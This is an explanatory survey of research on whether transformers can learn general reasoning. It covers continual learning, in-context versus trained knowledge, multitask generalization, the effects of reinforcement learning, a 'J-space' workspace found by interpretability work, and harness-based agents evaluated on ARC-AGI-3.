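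The ranking changed when the model had to learn facts that Wikipedia editors had altered between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on the altered facts, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unaltered facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT did worse, and its score on unaltered facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Preserving earlier predictions helps when they are still true but makes learning harder when some of them need to change. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made the largest gain of any method that changes the weights, 6.2 points. It was also the only one of these methods whose scores on altered and unaltered facts didn't move in opposite directions. But GRPO got worse in a test on predicting share prices, where the reward was noisy.

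Two methods that use a small state or add-on forgot little but also learned little. In-place TTT can't accumulate knowledge because it resets after every input. Cartridges, which trains a small add-on for each stage and leaves the rest of the model fixed, barely changed the score on altered facts. Temporary learning can still be useful when the task is temporary, as when the Hierarchical Reasoning Model trained on the example pairs of ARC test puzzles.

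Notes and training both helped with practical skills. In a simulated email program, agents had to complete chains of actions, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model a growing file of advice from earlier attempts raised its success on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. An 8-billion-parameter model completed no three-step chains until the researchers trained it on a stronger model's successful attempts. It then completed 40% of them, but only 7% of ten-step chains.

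### Must a new concept enter the weights first?

Byrnes argued in 2020 that a model would have to move a new idea into its weights before it could build on that idea effectively. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this fairly directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They taught Gemini 1.5 Flash facts made of nonsense words, either by training the model on them or by placing the same texts in its context. The model then had to draw conclusions from these facts, such as inferring that all troff are yomp from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon".

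The model generally drew inferences more easily from facts in its context than from facts it had been trained on. The difference was largest in a test with descriptions of fictional celebrities. After training on sentences that gave the name first, the model almost never identified the celebrity from the description, but with the same sentences in its context, it was nearly always right. Context helped less in a test with an invented hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. When the texts gave only a category's place in the hierarchy, the model had trouble inferring the category's other properties, whether it had trained on the texts or had them in its context.

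Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, found the same advantage in larger open models that had to answer without written reasoning. The questions formed chains of facts, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" In one condition, the prompt contained the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 misleading chains. In the other, the models had to rely on their weights, and the researchers used only chains whose individual facts the model knew. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models scored as follows:

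| Facts to combine | Facts in the context | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | at least 94% | – |
| 4 or more | 81% for Kimi at 4, 29% at 6 | at most 12% |

One likely reason is that attention can fetch a fact from the context at many layers, whereas a fact stored in the weights may sit in layers that come too early for the second step. Facts in the context can still be hard to combine. When the prompt listed the links of a random network, the same models could name a direct neighbour of a given point almost every time, but a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time.

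Byrnes's claim is therefore wrong for one or two steps. Models can build on an idea that exists only in their context, and ordinary training often makes the idea harder to use. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), too, models recalled single facts almost perfectly after further training, but remained at chance on two-step questions about entities that had never appeared in such questions during pretraining.

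The other half of his proposal, training the model on newly written paragraphs that use the idea, did better. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model, rather than a person, write the new text. With the training texts in its context, the model rephrased them, reversed them and worked out what followed from combining them. Training on these inferences as well as the original texts largely closed the gap, and in many cases the trained model did better than one with the facts in its context. The 24 varied examples of O'Neill and colleagues work on the same principle.

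No experiment here comes close to the 500 insights, each building on earlier ones, that Byrnes thought an invention might need. With the best method that O'Neill and colleagues tried, adding 20 facts lowered a small model's general performance by 19 points, so hundreds of such updates would probably ruin the model. Keeping the insights as text avoids this damage, and a model that writes out its steps can combine more of them than it could in a single pass. But the model has to find the right ones each time, and *HANDBOOK.md* suggests that even strong models miss relevant rules in a long text.

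## Does training on many tasks produce general reasoning?

Memory and retrieval change the information a model can use while it reasons, but its reasoning procedures come from training. Researchers have long hoped that training on enough different tasks will make those procedures general.

The argument is about cost. A network can learn a separate trick for each task, or one procedure that many tasks share. Suppose each trick takes up an amount c of the network's capacity. The shared procedure takes up a larger amount C, plus a small amount a to adapt it to each task. For n tasks, the shared procedure is cheaper when

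C + n·a < n·c, which means n > C / (c − a).

With enough tasks, a network should therefore learn the general procedure. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that training on several tasks encourages a network to share internal representations between them, which helps it learn a further task. Too much sharing can cause mistakes, as when a student who knows that "dog" is *cane* in Italian expects a similar word in Spanish, where it is *perro*.

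The inequality can't show whether training produces general reasoning, because training doesn't directly minimize the resources a solution needs. It makes many small changes to the weights, each of which lowers the error on the training data, and it may arrive at a collection of tricks first. Tricks can also produce high scores on new examples of a familiar task, so those scores don't settle the question either. Stronger evidence would be success on whole families of tasks kept out of training, on longer inputs than the model has seen, or on new combinations of familiar parts.

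### Learning to follow instructions

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested the first of these in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They started with a language model with 137 billion parameters and sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They rewrote every example as an instruction in plain English. To test the model on one cluster, they fine-tuned a copy on only the other clusters.

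The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in its prompt. As the researchers increased the number of training task clusters from one to seven, average performance on three other clusters kept rising, with no sign of levelling off.

But much of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions. Versions trained on the same examples without the instructions did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. FLAN beat the original model on just three of seven sentence-completion tests, which covered common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. Instruction tuning seems to have made existing abilities easier to use more than it added new ways of reasoning.

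After training on many tasks, models with 68 billion parameters or more improved on unfamiliar tasks, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. This also weakens the argument that limited capacity pushes networks towards shared procedures, because small models should then have gained the most. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

T0, a similar project from the same year, had more success with a smaller model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports that T0 often outperformed larger models on tasks it had not been trained on. The largest of these models was 16 times its size, according to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023).

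### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind extended the approach beyond text with Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Generalist Agent*. Gato, a transformer with 24 layers and 1.2 billion parameters, uses a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Words, image patches, button presses and joint movements all become tokens in one sequence, and the network learns to predict what an expert agent did next.

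Gato trained on 604 tasks, though 254 of them come from a single 3D environment. On more than 450 of the 604, it scored more than halfway from random play to the expert's level. That is an impressive range for one small network, but it had trained on all of these tasks.

Reed and colleagues also kept four tasks out of training, then gave a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared networks with different earlier training:

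| New task | What earlier training contributed |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Training on everything helped most, then training on similar control tasks. Text and images alone didn't help. |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | The order was the same, with a smaller gap. Text and images alone made the result worse. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D environment | Other tasks in that environment were enough. Text and images alone also helped. |
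| Boxing on Atari | Nothing helped, and a network with no earlier training did best. |

Gato's skills carried over to new tasks that resembled old ones in what the network saw or had to do. The researchers suspect that they didn't carry over to *Boxing* because it looked too different from everything else. In a robot experiment, all earlier demonstrations had shown a red block being stacked on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network that learned the new task from scratch.

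Training on many tasks also lowered Gato's performance on Atari games. Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 games, whereas a transformer of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44. A larger Gato might have closed that gap, but the researchers kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

### Correct shortcuts that break

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to track the state of 19 simple machines, including the light switch and the five cups. The lists had 100 inputs, but the networks had at most 16 layers, so they couldn't process one input per layer. They had to learn what the researchers call a shortcut, which is a solution that uses far fewer layers than there are steps, such as combining shuffles in pairs.

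Training found such solutions for every machine. The best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new lists, and the network can't have memorised the answers, because it had seen at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists. For a machine that moves left or right along a row and stops at the ends, some attention heads learned to find the last time the machine reached an end, as in a construction the researchers had worked out on paper.

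A shortcut in this sense can be a correct algorithm, but the learned versions were fragile. For the light switch, the network apparently counted the flips and then looked up whether the count was odd. In a random list of 100 inputs where half are flips on average, the count is nearly always between 35 and 65. A count of 90 almost never appears in such lists, so the network gets almost no training on whether 90 is odd or even. Accuracy fell when test lists had an unusual proportion of flips or were longer than the training lists.

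An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, made no mistakes in either test. It only has to store whether the light is on, so it doesn't need to count. The transformer did equally well once Liu and colleagues trained it to write down the state after each input and made its attention favour recent tokens. Neither change increased the variety of tasks it was trained on.

### Familiar pieces in "Faith and Fate"

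*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a better-known study of larger models, found that written steps did not help. It tested multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

The researchers then trained GPT-3 on up to 1.8 million examples of one task. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the data showed every step. Training for about 60 passes through the multiplication data, which cost $50,000, did not produce the delayed improvement that the small "grokked" networks showed on two-step questions.

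To see what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph leading from single-digit products through sums and carries to the answer. The partial calculations in a graph had appeared in the training data more often when the model was right than when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the model was matching familiar pieces of calculation instead of applying a general method. This evidence is a correlation, but another result also supports this conclusion. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the steps, so it can't have reached those answers by following its steps correctly.

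Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion from mistakes in carrying digits.

Written steps fixed the failures on the light switch task but not on multiplication, probably because each new state of the switch depends only on the previous state and one input, which are easy to find. Long multiplication requires picking out the right digits from many partial results, and their positions shift as the numbers get longer.

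Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers may be inherently limited in tasks that combine many steps, and later models have overturned the more pessimistic readings of this. Yuan and colleagues, for example, attributed low scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, to the intrinsic difficulty of exact reasoning. The best score they cite is 29.2%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

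The finding that accuracy drops on longer problems has held up better. Models can now solve much longer problems than before, but without tools, even GPT-5.6 Sol failed on nearly all the deepest problems in the synthetic test described earlier.

*Faith and Fate* and the automata experiments both trained each model on only one task. Their results therefore don't rule out that training on many tasks would lead to better solutions.

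### A language that changes in every lesson

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested that idea almost directly. They challenged a 1988 argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that neural networks lack people's ability to recombine what they know. For example, people who learn the verb "skip" immediately understand "skip backwards".

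The experiment used an invented language whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "repeat three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new phrases. They were right 80.7% of the time.

The network was an ordinary transformer with just 1.4 million parameters. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules, so "dax" could be a colour in one episode and an operation in the next. Because memorised meanings would not carry over between episodes, the network had to infer meanings from the examples and combine them. With its weights frozen, it then got 82.4% of answers right on the test that people had taken, which used rules that had not appeared in training.

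The network closely matches people partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately added human-like mistakes to its training data, at about the rate people made them. When they took only the network's top-ranked answers, their best run got everything right.

On SCAN, a standard test in which a network turns commands into actions, a change in training greatly reduced a transformer's errors without a change in architecture. The network sees the command "jump" only on its own and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". Transformers with the same architecture got 99.27% of these commands wrong after ordinary training and 0.22% wrong after training in which word meanings kept changing.

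However, even after this training, the network failed every SCAN command that needed a longer sequence of actions than any in training, and every sentence with one of three new structures in another test. It did handle outputs in the invented language that were longer than those in the 14 examples, but its training episodes had included practice at this. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task is of a kind the network has practised, even if its content is new, but that it doesn't by itself enable a network to handle other kinds of task.

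*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* also reports that a network trained on a range of tasks could infer rules from a few examples and apply them to new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, the network learned the rules better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed with others.

These results refine the original hypothesis. The number of tasks matters less than whether they vary in a way that makes tricks fail. If each task rewards its own trick, a model may learn a separate trick for each one, however many tasks it trains on.

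### Does practice at mathematics help elsewhere?

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program rewards each with 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method best, so it matters whether training on them improves reasoning in general.

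To find out, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning. Another learned to imitate correct solutions to the same problems, written by a larger model. Each percentage is an average over four benchmarks:

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks with little reasoning |
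|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28 | 30 | 46 |
| After imitation | 50 | 45 | 21 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54 | 51 | 53 |

"Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, programming and planning, and the last column covers things like following instructions and answering questions about a text. (The paper gives 60 instead of 51 for reinforcement learning, but its four individual scores average 51.)

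Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved the model's mathematics, but imitation badly damaged its everyday abilities. Reinforcement learning probably did less damage because it trains the model on text the model wrote itself, which changes the model less. Huan and colleagues confirmed that the internal vectors and predictions of the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model's. They found the same contrast among more than 20 existing reasoning models.

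Most of the apparent transfer to other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, where the original model scored 11% and every trained version scored between 65% and 69%. Part of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format. On the other three benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the average from 37% to 46%, while imitation hardly changed it.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) later varied both the practice problems and the source of the reward. Practice on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model rating the answers, improved performance in mathematics and programming nearly as much as practice on mathematics did. But gains in open-ended writing were limited when the reward came from a program that checks answers. The experiments used small models that did not reason at length. Still, if practice on chat prompts improves mathematics almost as much as practice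 on mathematics does, much of the improvement is unlikely to be new mathematical skill.

### New ability or better odds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for this conclusion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They measured how many problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

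1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning then raises its chance on the first to 80% but lowers its chance on the second to 0.01%. The average success rate rises from 1% to 40% with one attempt per problem, but falls from 92% to 51% with 256 attempts, if one correct attempt counts as solving the problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, across several model families and training algorithms. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

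Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among the hardest school word problems that an original model solved, 24 out of 25 had at least one properly reasoned solution. The original models also gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend the range of problems it could solve, so the limit came from the training method and not from the network.

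*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, at least for training that follows a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues limit their own conclusion to the methods of the time, and expect that longer training and interaction with an environment might do more.

Ability and reliability are also hard to separate in long tasks. At 90% accuracy per step, a model without error correction would need about 26,000 attempts for a 50% chance of completing a 100-step task at least once, but at 99% it succeeds in more than a third of attempts. Better reliability alone can therefore make new tasks feasible. In real use, hundreds of attempts help only if there is a way to recognise the correct one.

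### When tasks compete

Recent work on reinforcement learning across several domains suggests that combining varied training problems isn't enough to ensure that a model learns shared procedures.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) measured how much training in one domain helps in others and found large differences between domains. Some are easy to improve in but help little elsewhere, so a training program that always picks the domain with the fastest progress can get stuck in them. The paper proposes choosing the next domain based on both how much the model is currently learning there and whether the resulting weight changes would also help in other domains.

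Domain labels are a poor guide to which skills problems share. *FEAST* (2026) points out that problems from different domains can exercise the same skill, and that a model can learn much more from one problem than from another in the same domain. It therefore groups problems by the capability they train. *CARE-RL* (2026) addresses cases where learning a new domain damages abilities learned from earlier ones.

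*SEAgent* (2025) found that a software agent trained on several programs at once did worse than agents that each specialised in one. It then trained the specialists first, had a single model imitate their successes, and let that model practise on all the programs. The final model outperformed the specialists, so whether broad training helped depended on the order of training.

### How many examples does it take?

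People seem to learn from far less data than neural networks, but how much less depends on the kind of learning being compared. In Lake and Baroni's test, the network learned from 14 examples in its context, without changing its weights, and did about as well as people given the same examples.

The network reached that point after training on 100,000 episodes, each with up to 24 examples, and going through the full set of episodes 50 times. People also arrived with years of experience, so the 14 examples they saw were not all of their training. But people don't learn a language by practising on 100,000 artificial ones, and Lake and Baroni say that their procedure is not a realistic model of childhood.

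Large language models show the same imbalance on a larger scale. FLAN's original model trained on a collection of 2.49 trillion tokens. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear roughly 150 million words, less than a ten-thousandth of that number.

*Modelling cognitive flexibility* describes training on many related tasks as a way to acquire good starting assumptions. The trained network behaves as if it had a statistical prior about what a new task is likely to be. The initial training is slow, but it lets the network learn later tasks faster, depending on how well they fit the prior. Gato matched the expert system it had learned from after only 10 demonstrations of stacking unfamiliar shapes. It needed 500 demonstrations to reach a 60% success rate at stacking blue on green, a task that a person would presumably just need to be told to do.

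Broad training lets models learn quickly from their context, but storing new knowledge in their weights remains inefficient, as O'Neill and colleagues found when they tried to teach a language model 20 invented facts.

### What breadth can replace

Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is the clearest case where training made a new design unnecessary. A standard transformer learned to recombine words systematically without added components for handling symbols. Changing the training tasks can be enough to fix failures of this kind, where suitable weights exist but ordinary training doesn't find them.

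The choice of training tasks cannot add layers to a forward pass or let fixed weights store new information. Overcoming these limits requires written intermediate steps, loops, memory or continued training.

Longer problems fall in between. Transformers can handle them by writing out the steps, but they have to learn a procedure that still works at unfamiliar lengths, and so far varied training alone has not reliably taught them one. The LSTM learned such a procedure for the light switch task with little training, because its design allows few solutions other than updating one state at a time. Architecture and training can therefore partly substitute for each other. But the LSTM's advantage was specific to tasks of that form, and a developer who wants one model for everything can't choose an architecture to fit each task.

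## Do transformers develop modules or a shared workspace through training?

A transformer's layers all have the same parts, but each part has its own weights, and training changes them separately. Two attention heads that start out interchangeable can end up doing different things. In Liu's small networks, some heads specialised in finding the last time a machine reached the end of its row. So a uniform layout doesn't rule out specialised modules, or a shared memory that connects them. Soar and ACT-R have both by design, but a transformer would have to develop them during training.

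### Units for language, units for reasoning

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, distinguish knowing a language's rules and patterns (formal skill) from using language to achieve something (functional skill), which also takes reasoning and knowledge of the world. The human brain uses largely different networks for the two, and some people who have lost most of their language can still do arithmetic or play chess. The paper argued that language models had become good at formal skill but were unreliable at functional skill, and that mastering both might require separate mechanisms.

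In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) looked for such mechanisms. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. The researchers made the same comparison in 18 language models and selected the units whose responses differed most. Switching these units off badly damaged performance on language tests, while switching off randomly chosen units did not. Similar searches for units specialised in logical or social reasoning succeeded in some models but not in others.

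For these units to count as a module, removing them should also spare other abilities. This is hard to test for language units because every reasoning question is text, so a model may fail one only because it can't understand the question. The opposite pattern, impaired reasoning with intact grammar, is easier to recognise, and researchers at Anthropic have since found an example.

### Experts that aren't modules

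The "experts" in a mixture of experts are rarely modules for a particular subject or mental ability. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) found that their model used much the same experts for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and a mixed collection of scientific papers. The choice of experts depended more clearly on the form of the text. For instance, the spaces that indent computer code tended to go to the same experts.

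An expert is a single feed-forward network within one layer, so it can't collect information from other positions, and experts are selected again at the next layer. Developers usually train the model to spread tokens fairly evenly across experts so that none goes unused. Dividing the network into experts is mainly a way to store more in the weights without using all of them for every token.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) divided an existing language model into experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and trained each one first on examples that suited its role. Removing an expert mainly hurt performance in its own field. On reasoning benchmarks, the model matched or beat comparable models without assigned roles. Imposed modules therefore don't have to reduce performance, and they make a model easier to inspect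 and steer. But the advantage was modest and the models were small, so this is weak evidence that general reasoning needs such modules.

### A common format for results

Specialised processes also need a way to share their results. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly in isolation from one another. They compete to place content in a workspace with limited capacity, which broadcasts the winning content to all of them (summarised in Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Someone who notices a smell of burning can then name it, remember the pan on the stove and walk to the kitchen, although different processes handle speech, memory and movement.

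Every layer in a transformer reads from the residual stream, so in one sense all results are available to later layers. But a layer can use a result only if its weights fit the format in which an earlier layer stored it. A workspace would require a common format that many parts of the network can write and read.

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, explains why training might produce a shared workspace. His essay is one of the replies Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" whether or not a question about his sport follows. Many later calculations might need that fact, and if the model always represents basketball in the same way, they can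 all use it without separate translations.

### How to find the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a common format, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that the model should be able to put any content in a workspace into words.

Brauer and colleagues had read DeepSeek's internal vectors by applying the model's final matrix to them directly. That assumes lower layers use the same coordinates as the top one, which is a poor approximation far from the output. The Jacobian lens estimates the conversion instead. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in it would change the top-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

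J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(top, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying a vector by J(ℓ) and then applying the final matrix gives a ranked list of the tokens that the vector makes more likely, either immediately or later. The average removes effects that occur in only one context. The method gives one direction per token in each layer. The J-space is the set of all vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights.

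The lens often finds words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's word list in that order, each at a higher layer than the last.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses what the lens finds by changing it in the middle of a pass. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider component for an ant component and left the rest of the vector alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

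In a harder test, the researchers checked whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the vector that encode the same concept. They built a vector for each intermediate answer by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, without using the lens. The J-space component accounted for only about 10–15% of these vectors' variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the J-space component at its original value, the answer changed in only 6% of trials.

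A shared format should also let different calculations use the same content. Replacing France with China in the J-space could change the model's answers about capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 such functions, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, so either the model handles them outside the workspace or the lens doesn't capture their real format.

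Changing the contents of the J-space affected only some of the model's processing. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position across a range of layers, sparing those for tokens the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. Scores for translation, summaries and analogies fell well below those of Haiku 4.5. But the model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, recognise sentiment and answer the multiple-choice questions of MMLU.

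Removing a model's J-space hurt its performance on school word problems much less when the model could write out its steps. The written results seem to replace part of what the J-space otherwise does. Anthropic's summary for general readers is therefore too sweeping when it describes a model without its J-space as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

### Does it have the structure of a workspace?

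Gurnee and colleagues also looked for structural features that the theory predicts:

| Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|
| A distinct stage of processing | Meaningful content appears about 38% of the way up the stack. From about 92%, the vectors mainly encode the next token. |
| Limited capacity | About 25 directions are active at once and explain at most 10% of the variance. From a list of unrelated words, only about six remain present. |
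| Abrupt entry | When the input is a blend of two country names, lower layers represent the blend. From about 38%, the vector represents mostly one country or the other. |
| Broadcasting | Feed-forward sublayers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and a few attention heads copy them to later positions. |

Researchers tested broadcasting directly by switching off attention heads. Switching off the 1% of heads that best copied J-space content changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers planted a concept in the model's activations and asked what it had detected, switching off those same heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads didn't lower that rate.

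Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the theory's complete architecture. They identified no self-contained modules competing for access, and they don't know what determines which content enters the J-space. Broadcasting also goes only upward through the layers, whereas in the brain it depends on loops. The lens is incomplete too. It has directions only for concepts that fit into a single token, and it shows which concepts are present but not how they relate.

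### What the replies dispute

Patrick Butlin and three other researchers separate three claims in their reply. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, which they consider well supported. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified system with shared mechanisms, which they consider plausible but unproven. The strongest is that this system connects specialised modules, as in the original theory, but they point out that nobody has shown such modules.

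Their main objection is that the lens picks directions because they influence the output, so it is unsurprising that these directions have unusually wide effects, and each might have them for a different reason. The attention heads are some evidence of a shared mechanism, but the reported scores are averages and could hide heads that copy only part of the J-space. They also warn that the capacity estimate leaves out any concepts the lens can't detect.

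*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the lens to a Bayes filter, an algorithm that estimates hidden states from a series of observations. Without any information about those states, the lens separated components that corresponded to them. This suggests that the lens can recover real internal variables, but it doesn't establish whether the variables in a language model belong to one system.

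Nanda reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he is not convinced of every detail of its structure. He considered a simpler explanation for the swaps. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, swapping the country would change the answer directly, without a second step of reasoning. The results in Claude count against this explanation, because swaps of the intermediate answer took effect at lower layers than swaps of the final answer. But in some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

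### A workspace with loops

The brain's workspace relies on recurrent activity, so looped transformers might have a better workspace than ordinary ones. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, with the ordinary Qwen3.6-27B. It treated each repetition of a layer as a separate layer so that the same lens would work on all three models. Each model developed a workspace, but the two looped models maintained its contents in different ways.

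Ouro is trained to produce a usable next-token prediction at the end of each pass through its stack of layers, so it converts its conclusions into a token-like format and rebuilds the workspace in the next pass. When asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", it represented Italy in successive passes, but a linear map from one pass to the next did not preserve the concept. The researchers had to intervene in every remaining pass to change a concept permanently, because the model otherwise tended to restore the original.

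Huginn kept a concept through all 16 repetitions of its middle block, but reading or changing the concept worked only over a span of about two repetitions. The experiments indicate that Huginn recomputes it on each pass from the input, which it receives again each time, rather than holding it in a lasting memory. The three models also differ in size and training, so looping alone may not explain every contrast between them. But all three have a workspace, so loops don't seem necessary for one.

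### What the resemblance says about reasoning

A common format helps explain how a model can combine facts in ways that were not in its training. Many calculations can use the same stored concept, so the model doesn't need a separate mechanism for every combination. This is a functional similarity to the brain, and it makes a transformer look less like a collection of unrelated mechanisms.

But the workspace doesn't provide more sequential steps. In the arithmetic example, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. On a much longer sum, the model would run out of layers no matter how well the workspace functioned, whereas a person can keep developing a thought over many cycles.

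Transformers also have an advantage over the brain, because attention can retrieve exact representations from much earlier in the context, while human working memory fades within seconds.

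## What do the strongest systems show about the need for a new architecture?

GPT-6 Astra and Claude almost always run inside a harness, the software that manages their context and tools, rather than as bare transformers. Their achievements are therefore evidence about the model and harness together.

### A cognitive architecture around the model

Sumers and colleagues, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), treat such a system as a cognitive architecture with a language model as its core component. An agent in their framework has memories, actions and a decision cycle. External actions affect the world. Internal actions retrieve something from long-term memory, reason about what is in working memory, or store something new. In each cycle the agent plans, chooses an action and carries it out. The parts match Soar's fairly well:

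| | Soar | A deployed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Sensor data, goals, intermediate results | The context |
| Long-term memory for facts and events | Semantic and episodic memory | Files and databases that the harness can search |
| Skills | If-then rules | The model's weights and the harness's code |
| Decision cycle | Propose, compare and carry out operators | The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result |
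| Learning | New rules, preferences and memories | New notes, usually with the weights unchanged |

The model has to do more than any single part of Soar. It has no impasses to trigger a lookup or longer reasoning, so it has to detect when either is needed. It also has to retrieve its saved notes, whereas a new rule in Soar fires whenever its conditions match.

But an ordinary transformer can be part of a system that loops for hours and keeps a record of what it has done. The practical question is what such a system still can't do, and whether replacing the transformer with a different network would help.

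### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar by trying it out. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and their designers avoided anything that resembled an existing game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished it the first time they saw it.

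If people typically need h moves for a level and the system needs a, the level scores

(h / a)²,

with a cap for systems that are faster than people. Twice as many moves as a person earns 25%. A run stops at five times the human number, when a completed level would still earn 4%. Later levels count for more. Only moves count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

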